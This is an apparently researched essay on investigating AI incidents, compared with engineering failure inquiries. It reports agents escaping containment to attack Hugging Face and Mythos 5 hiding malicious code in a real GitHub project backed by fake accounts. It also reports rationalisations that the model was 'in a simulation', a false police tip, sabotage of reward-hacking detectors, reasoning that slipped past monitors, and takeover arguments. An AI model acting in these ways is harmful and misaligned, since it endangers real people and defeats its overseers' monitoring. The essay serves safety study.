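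OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. METR's private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about the main model's training. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

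Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI in a public letter of limiting independent accountability, and asked whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. The office also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, because an employee had told *Time* that related incidents had been happening for a while. METR's agreement had excluded that question.

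Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in Fortune that the public knew of the hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is truer of the incident's cause than of the incident itself, since Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But Hugging Face did not have the agents' reasoning, so it could not have learned what METR learned about their motives.

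METR says in its defence that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that harsh treatment could discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It admitted that this influenced its choices while drafting and negotiating redactions, but said it stood by its substantive conclusions. It also said OpenAI shared more data each time the investigators asked. The report supports part of this defence, because it describes its own limitations at length and is unflattering to OpenAI's agents.

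The defence is weaker on the choice of questions. An investigator can be honest within a scope that leaves out the most embarrassing matter, and readers tend to remember the findings rather than the exclusions. PennDOT, the state transportation department, supplied the first version of the NTSB's computer model of the Fern Hollow Bridge, but it could not stop the NTSB from investigating it. METR could investigate OpenAI's agents but not OpenAI. Any organisation that needs an invitation to the next investigation will struggle to widen the scope by itself.

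### New terms at Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered METR broader access. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of October 15, 2026, carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest one need its approval to publish.

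METR's latest published reviews don't yet show how well these terms work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed a veto. They had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

On November 5 METR published two more reviews, both on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially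 harmful and would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the work predated the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it.

McCandlish's argument about speed is reasonable. Bridge investigators rarely have this problem, since publishing how a gusset plate failed mostly helps people avoid the same failure. The drawback is that readers have to trust METR's judgment. They have some reason to, because METR partly disagrees with the company in the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

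These reviews were not incident investigations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now also investigating the three intrusions that Anthropic found in its transcripts. That investigation will be a better test of whether outsiders can trace a failure back to training. Another concern is that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that companies doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer.

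### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary. No US agency has had a role in AI like the NTSB's in transport, so other officials have tried to fill the gap. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, 42 attorneys general opened a wider inquiry, and House Democrats sent 23 questions. Republican Senator Josh Hawley then started his own investigation. The preservation demand may prove the most useful of these, because a later investigator can analyse a transcript that nobody had time to read, if it still exists.

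Members of Congress have also proposed bills, including one from Senator Ed Markey and the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. In September 2026, IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, thought the chance of passing any AI safety law before the November election might be remote. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. With that notice, the government would know that something had happened, but an investigator would still need access to find out why.

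California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. It's unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would qualify. The law doesn't create a body to investigate what developers report.

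In October the Trump administration went further by requiring AI companies to notify those affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, though the legal force of this requirement is unclear. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, links the requirement to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had submitted forms on outside websites without authorisation. One model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Notification would help because a police department has no way of knowing that an anonymous tip came from an AI system unless someone tells it.

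European law deals more directly with evidence. The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct how they functioned. Companies must keep the logs for a time, and developers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The logging rules should make the middle rows of the evidence table more reliable, since logs would exist even if the operator had not thought to keep them. But an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Many general-purpose agents may also fall outside the high-risk category.

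Separate European guidance covers developers of general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked these developers to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root cause, but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to use. Part of the difficulty is technical. Regulators could fairly easily copy the NTSB's powers into an AI law, but NTSB engineers can calculate what load a steel plate should carry, and nobody has a comparable calculation for a model's weights.

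## Can an AI system's failure be repeated and its cause isolated?

Nobody can calculate what a model's weights should do, but anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model again and see what it does. Engineers found out how weak the Hyatt Regency connections were in a similar way, by building copies and loading them. For a learned system the equivalent is replay, which works like this:

1. Pick a moment in the transcript, usually just before the harmful action, and collect everything the model had in front of it then, including its instructions, the results of its earlier actions and its own notes.
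2. Load the same version of the weights with the same settings.
3. Let the model continue from that moment many times, and count how often it takes the harmful action.
4. Change one thing, such as a sentence in the notes, and do the whole set again.

Many runs are necessary because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then usually picks one at random. The same input can therefore lead to different actions, and an investigator can learn very little from a single replay.

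In some ways this is a better test than engineers can run on steel, because a copy of the model's weights is exact and doesn't wear out, even after 200 runs. A complete transcript also preserves the model's input, which is the equivalent of the load on a structure. The Hyatt Regency team had to estimate that load from television footage.

A failure is harder to repeat if the original run used websites or dealt with people. The investigator has to supply their replies, and invented replies may differ from the real ones. Outside investigators may also lack the right model, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack.

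### The GitHub incident

The developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, both used replay-style experiments to study an incident from July 2026. AISI had asked Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what a model could do if someone misused it.

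When the intended methods failed, the model noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise. It then submitted a working bug fix to the project with malicious code hidden in it, and set up fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer rejected the submission twice, and the run ended when time ran out.

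Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) counts 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns against comparing the models on those numbers, because AISI did not establish that it had tested them under matching conditions, and one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 17 actions.

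Replay can supply the matching conditions. Anthropic replayed the transcript of the GitHub attack from before the attack began and from after it was under way. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a Spanish-language account, gives these results for Mythos 5:

| Where the replay started | What Anthropic changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | Nothing | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
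| Before the attack | Model's notes now warned of harm to real people | Started the attack in 13% |
| Attack under way | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Attack under way | Inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic also put other models in the same position. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three of them started the attack in 0 to 13% of replays under similar conditions, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

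The 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 attacks a stranger whenever it takes a test like this. The replays started after the model had already run out of intended methods and found the wrong project. For an attack by this route:

P(attack) = P(reaching that point) × P(attacking from that point)

If one run in 43 reached that point, for example, the attack would occur in about 2% of runs (0.023 × 0.83). The replays measure only how often the attack occurs once a run reaches that point. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often runs reach it.

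### How much the percentages show

Kumari and Infobae give the rates without the number of replays, which matters for how far to trust them. Suppose Anthropic ran 100 replays for each model. The standard error of the difference between two proportions, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Each p is a proportion and each n is its number of replays. The standard error is 0.050 for 83% and 13%, the rate for the closest of the other models. The difference is 70 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 60 to 80 points. With only 30 replays per model, the interval would be 52 to 88 points. So the conclusion that the models differ hardly depends on the missing number of replays, unless it was tiny.

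The inserted evidence might not have caused the change from 2% to 5%, because with 100 replays in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 points. Anthropic would have needed roughly 600 replays in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference that small. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because the model kept going in about 95% of replays after seeing evidence that should have stopped it.

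These intervals cover only random variation between replays. All the replays began from one transcript, so a thousand more would measure the model's behavior in this situation more precisely but wouldn't show how it behaves in a different one. AISI's separate experiments are therefore more useful than extra replays would have been.

Because the transcript was the same for every model, the comparison shows that something about Mythos 5 made the attack much more likely in this situation. It doesn't show what, because the models differ in training data, rewards and size. The other models were also continuing from notes that Mythos 5 had written, which they may have read more sceptically than their own. Anthropic's edits to the notes isolate a cause better, since they change only a few words while the model stays the same.

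Anthropic attributes the model's persistence after the attack began to what it calls momentum, meaning that the model's own progress notes led it to treat its approach as settled and discount later signs of harm. The table is consistent with this explanation, although its two halves measure different decisions, starting an attack and abandoning one.

### AISI's version of the experiment

AISI built simulated copies of the evaluation instead. When a task's history grows too long for a model to process at once, the system replaces it with a summary. AISI wrote a standard summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far, gave it to the model, and either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. The researchers could then compare the model's answers with its actions.

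Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

AISI also edited the summary several times to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that its own edits cut the rate from 83% to 13%.

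Both sets of edits warned of harm to real people, but the experiments differed in other ways. Anthropic edited the model's own notes in the original transcript, at a point before the attack, while AISI wrote a new summary and used it in a simulated copy of the evaluation. AISI's summary may also have made the attack look like a plan already in progress, so momentum could have affected the result. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed, and an experiment that varied them one at a time could show which did. Until someone runs that experiment, "the model ignores warnings" is too general a description of either result.

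Anthropic had already seen that different models can do similar things for different reasons. In September it published replays of the three intrusions it had found in its own transcripts. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, behaved much the same when the clues made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model had stopped of its own accord in the real incident but carried on in most replays, so a single transcript would have made that model look more reassuring than it was.

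### What the model wrote about its reasons

Investigators can also use replay to check the chain of thought. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this. It described the earlier incidents as closer to operational failures, in which a misconfigured test had misled the model. In September it withdrew that reading and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

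Anthropic changed its mind partly because of a simple experiment. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, without the task or the history. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. The evidence was the same, so the difference came from the context, and Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue. AISI found the same tendency in the GitHub case. According to The Indian Express, the model's false justifications always pointed towards a simulation, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes have pointed towards real targets.

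In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether earlier models disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, almost certainly because of the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, but Anthropic still lists unspoken reasoning among the limits of its method for Mythos 5.

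A misleading chain of thought can also defeat automatic monitoring. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 package upload, because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it.

The opposite mistake is to assume the worst from an action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when researchers fed it fake defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect the company, but closer examination showed that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, which it had been trained to ignore. That problem needs a different remedy from deception.

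A chain of thought is therefore best treated as a witness statement. Investigators can use it to choose which hypothesis to test, and in the Hugging Face case it pointed to a motive nobody had considered. But to test the hypothesis, they have to run an experiment that changes the supposed reason and check whether the behaviour changes too.

### From the model to its training

By replaying a failure, investigators can trace it to a particular model and to particular words in its input. Replay is good at finding what Ezell and colleagues call contextual factors and cognitive errors. The model's training is a system factor, and testing its role in the failure usually requires training another model.

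Developers have often stopped short of isolating a failure's cause. After an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* named several changes in that update, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This is plausible because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

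OpenAI fixed the problem by returning to the earlier version of the model, which confirmed only that the cause was somewhere in the update. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, counting none, so isolating the cause could have meant training up to eight versions and measuring flattery in each. OpenAI gave a hypothesis but reported no results from such an experiment. It admitted that some testers had felt the model was slightly off before release, and that it had no specific test for flattery.

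An ablation removes one ingredient of a model's training at a time and produces new weights, whereas replay keeps the weights and changes the input. Ablation is slower and much more expensive, and only someone with the training data and computing power can do it for a large model.

### Reproducing a failure in training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment of this kind. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests can make the program exit before any test can fail. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to them.

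The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also sometimes cooperated with users who had harmful aims.

In some versions of the study, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour dropped by 75–90%. So the cheating alone did not cause the misbehaviour, and it mattered whether the model had learned to cheat as something forbidden or as something allowed.

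The researchers controlled both the supposed cause and the remedy, so this is strong evidence that reward hacking can cause wider misalignment. It isn't evidence that reward hacking caused any particular incident, and the researchers made the cheating more likely by supplying the documents.

Tracing an incident back to training is harder. In 2026 Anthropic searched the training of its models, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of biased reasoning it had seen in Mythos 5. It found examples during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. But the rate did not rise as that training went on, which suggests the rewards were not directly encouraging the biased reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

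It did find that adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But a treatment can work without revealing the cause. For example, a protective coating would have slowed the rust on the Fern Hollow Bridge, but it would not have shown that the drains were blocked.

### Tracing a behaviour to data

Investigators would ideally like to name the training examples responsible, as a metallurgist can name the pit where a crack began. The direct way is to retrain the model without each suspect example and see what changes, but a large model learns from billions of documents. Data attribution methods estimate the result without retraining. One well-known method, influence functions, uses this approximation:

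influence of example z on behaviour b ≈ g_b · H⁻¹ g_z

- g_z is the push that training on example z gives to the weights.
- H measures how strongly the rest of the training resists movement in each direction.
- H⁻¹ g_z is therefore how far the weights actually move.
- g_b is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the behaviour more likely.

Structural engineers use the same form of equation to find how far a structure bends, multiplying the load by the inverse of the structure's stiffness. If the movement caused by example z is in the direction of g_b, z made the behaviour more likely.

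Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied an approximate version of the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that in larger models the most influential documents were more often related to an answer by idea than by wording. However, Bae and other colleagues had shown in 2022 that in neural networks the estimates often differ from the results of actual retraining. The method is therefore better for finding documents that may have caused an answer than for proving that one did.

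Reading the suspected training data may not reveal the cause either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model, built from the same starting weights and trained on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. A person reading the lists could not have noticed anything about owls, so an investigator looking there for the cause would have ruled out the data. This worked only when the two models were closely related, which limits how often it could matter, but developers commonly train new models on the output of their older ones.

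According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, only investigators with white-box access can use training-data attribution, and even they run into limits of scale and tools.

### Audits with a known answer

A diagnostic method is hard to test when nobody knows the true cause of a failure. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore planted a known cause in a model. They trained it on documents about supposed errors in the reward models that score AI answers during training. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others it had only seen described, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just a set of habits.

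Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. They talked to the model, searched the data, and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

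This is the best evidence so far that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the model had one planted aim, whereas Anthropic's search through Mythos 5's training found no single cause. So the three successes probably overstate how well the same methods would work after a real incident.

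Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. It reported in July 2025 that an agent working alone found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. Newer models would probably do better. But agents can also propose wrong answers, and after a real incident there is no known correct answer to check them against.

### Tests that the model recognises

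All of these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Unlike a steel beam, a language model may recognise signs of a test in its input. Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

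The newer models might hold back if the targets were real, in which case 30% is too high. Or they might have learned to behave well in anything that looks like a safety test, in which case the real rate is higher. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the GitHub experiments because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

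Testing on the real internet would remove the doubt, but it would also endanger strangers. In its later tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI had language models simulate the entire scenario so that no action could reach a real person. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 made the same claim in the GitHub incident, where the people were real.

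The same problem affects repairs. In the November 2025 study, Anthropic tried to correct the misbehaving model with ordinary safety training, using chatbot-style conversations. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in chat would have missed this. Developers therefore need to test a repair in situations that the repair did not cover.

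Anthropic has expanded its pre-release tests to include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, as well as tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. These should help to catch failures like the incidents it disclosed. The earlier tests did not reveal the risk of those incidents because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no legitimate answer. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

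## Are AI failures harder to learn from than collapses?

Anthropic could improve its tests because the incidents killed nobody and left transcripts to study. Engineers have learned from collapses in a similar way. After the Quebec Bridge fell, other engineers examined the wreck and built a stronger bridge in its place. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, argue that learning from failure this way won't work for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task. Nobody has built ASI yet. If such a system turned against people and could win, they argue, nobody would be left to investigate.

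### A single attempt

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky begins with cases outside AI. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. They had planned for mistakes, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

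NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers' best guess is that propellant vapours leaked through a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown other probes, but no ground test could reproduce those eleven months exactly.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to superintelligence:

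1. Any method for controlling a superintelligence has to come from experiments that don't kill everyone if they fail.
2. Those experiments use weaker systems, which can't overpower humanity. A weaker system that reasons correctly will know this.
3. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what a system would do if it could win. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion.
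4. The first system that could win is also the first real test of the method, and if the method fails, there is no second test.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of attempts matters. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The real advantage of repeated attempts is larger, because engineers learn from each failure.

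Yudkowsky says critics often attribute stronger claims to him. He doesn't claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, that earlier systems teach nothing, or that safety requires a complete mathematical theory.

### Readable failures and survivable ones

The comparison with collapses involves two separate claims. One is that people might not survive an AI failure to try again, and the other is that they might not be able to work out its cause. The examples so far show that either can be true without the other:

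| | Cause established | Cause uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work could continue | Hyatt Regency walkways | Naples Comet; GPT-4o's flattery |
| The project was lost | Viking 1 | Mars Observer |

NASA knew what had gone wrong with Viking 1 and still couldn't recover it. But both Mars failures ended only a mission, so the agency could use what it learned on later probes. A failure that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it, however clear its cause. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on whether people can diagnose the smaller failures that come first, and whether the lessons still hold for a much more capable system.

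The incidents of 2026 were survivable, and investigators could partly explain them. METR found out why the agents attacked Hugging Face but could not investigate how their training had contributed. If developers build much more capable systems before they can answer such questions about training, they will be relying on an incomplete understanding of past failures.

### How much carries over from weaker systems?

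Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the idea that there is a first critical attempt with the idea that researchers can't learn from failures before it. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, he accepts that there may be such an attempt but expects researchers to learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" beforehand. Another commenter thinks the disagreement is about how much of that learning will transfer, and that the essay's arguments can't settle this.

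That criticism seems fair. Mars Observer shows that careful testing can miss a fatal difference between the laboratory and space, but it doesn't show how often this happens. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes a similar point about machines built in America, which usually work in Australia because the differences between the two places don't affect them.

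Yudkowsky answers that the step to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that researchers understand the inside of AI models far less well than NASA understood space. His second point is the stronger one, because NASA could use physics to judge which differences between the Earth and Mars mattered, while AI researchers have no equally reliable theory for judging the differences between models.

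Developers can replay the failures of current models, which gives them an advantage over bridge engineers. Replay helps less with Yudkowsky's problem, because every safe replay puts the model in a situation where it can't overpower people.

The time available also matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, asks whether three years of work with near-human systems would change the conclusion, and thinks it would make the risk much harder to assess. Researchers could use the time to test methods on systems close to the dangerous level, and perhaps have those systems do some of the research. They would still have to take the last step to a system that could win against humanity, but that step could be smaller.

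### Do small incidents give enough warning?

Warning signs appear before many failures. Slabs sag, cracks open, and at Quebec engineers measured a bend in a chord two days before the bridge fell. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, considers the attack a major warning about AI. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together. Writing in a personal capacity, she judged that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also expected that agents would probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months.

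Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The agents were also trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, which is a long way from wanting to control a company. Her point that this may be the last clear warning is more persuasive. The agents disguised some of their commands to fool the scorer but made little effort to deceive human investigators. More capable agents might hide the evidence from people too, whereas a crack in a steel bar can be hard to find but doesn't change to avoid inspectors.

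Warnings are also useful only if someone collects them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that other high-risk industries systematically record near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes events that nearly caused harm, but the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers that rely mainly on automatic monitoring could therefore miss many of the small failures that would warn them of larger ones.

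### Can ordinary institutions contain the harm?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives regulators and companies time to adapt. They favour making society better able to limit many kinds of harm and recover from them.

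Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also reject the idea that AI is too unusual for existing safety methods. They point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its central tool is an error budget, which sets how much failure a service may have before its managers delay new features. For example, a service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month:

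0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 ≈ 43

Managers agree to the limit in advance, so engineers have a recognised reason to delay a launch. Kroll and colleagues say this works partly because outages hurt the company. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

Setting an error budget means accepting some failures. That is reasonable for a website and for most of the AI harms we see today, but not for a failure that nobody survives. Yudkowsky would also say that a plan for containing a superintelligence is part of the single attempt, because we couldn't revise the plan after it failed.

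Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow adoption would keep AI systems from gaining that much power. The Hugging Face attack weakens this reply, because the agents reached another company's systems during a test, before any customer had adopted the main model. But the attack also supports the case for ordinary institutions, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contacted the FBI, and outsiders later examined the records. Still, coping with this attack is weak evidence that those institutions would cope with agents much better at hiding.

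### What boiler makers knew

Steam boilers are a useful test of whether people need a complete theory before they can write good safety rules. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), the computer scientist Leveson thought software engineers were repeating the boiler makers' mistakes.

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 psi, and he opposed higher pressures because he feared explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which soon powered steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

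Engineers were learning quickly about the engine, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion weakened it or why it exploded. They added valves to release excess pressure and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because engineers had misunderstood the boiler and partly because operators overrode the safety devices to get more work out of it.

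The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then studied explosions for six years, with help from the first federal grant for technological research. Its reports disproved popular theories about the causes and gave guidelines for building safer boilers. Early laws made steamboat owners compensate the families of passengers killed through neglect, but they set no inspection criteria or qualifications for engineers, and explosions continued. In 1852 Congress passed a stronger law and created an agency to regulate steamboats, and accidents fell.

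Scientists did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850, so the 1852 law drew on test results, construction guidelines and decades of accidents, but no complete theory. Enforcement also mattered. By 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain, which had enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States, where the 1852 law did not cover most boilers. The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate was roughly 14 times as high. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in the number of boilers, but a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain it, since engineers in both countries could read the same research.

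This history supports writing AI rules before anyone fully understands the models. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because he doesn't ask for a complete theory and because boiler makers had hundreds of survivable explosions to learn from. Boilers also obey the same physical laws in use as in a test, but learned systems may not follow comparably stable rules.

Leveson also warned against safety measures that rest on untested assumptions. In one method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. This method relies on the versions failing independently, which experiments had cast doubt on. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. If a tenth of each version's failures are common to all three, that rises to at least 100 in a million.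 Developers who use one AI model to monitor another face the same problem, especially if they trained both on similar data.

### From one model to the next

A finding about the steel in one bridge applies to the next because plates of the same grade have similar strength and obey the same physical laws. But engineers can also apply a finding where it doesn't hold. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence to use it on the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the system differed in important ways on the new aircraft and pilots were not told, which led to fatal crashes.

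The 2026 incidents offer only indirect evidence on whether findings about one AI model apply to others. Rates of bad behaviour clearly don't transfer, since Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack far more often than the other models did in Anthropic's replays. A rate can also mean something different if a newer model recognises the test as a simulation.

Some kinds of failure recur, such as attacking despite acknowledging the harm, which AISI found in models from several companies. A fault found in one model is therefore a good reason to test its successor for it, but a poor guide to how often the successor will show it. This is less of a handicap than it would be in structural engineering, because rerunning a test on each new model costs much less than breaking a full-size copy of each new bridge. But the test must be safe to run, and the model must not detect that it is being tested.

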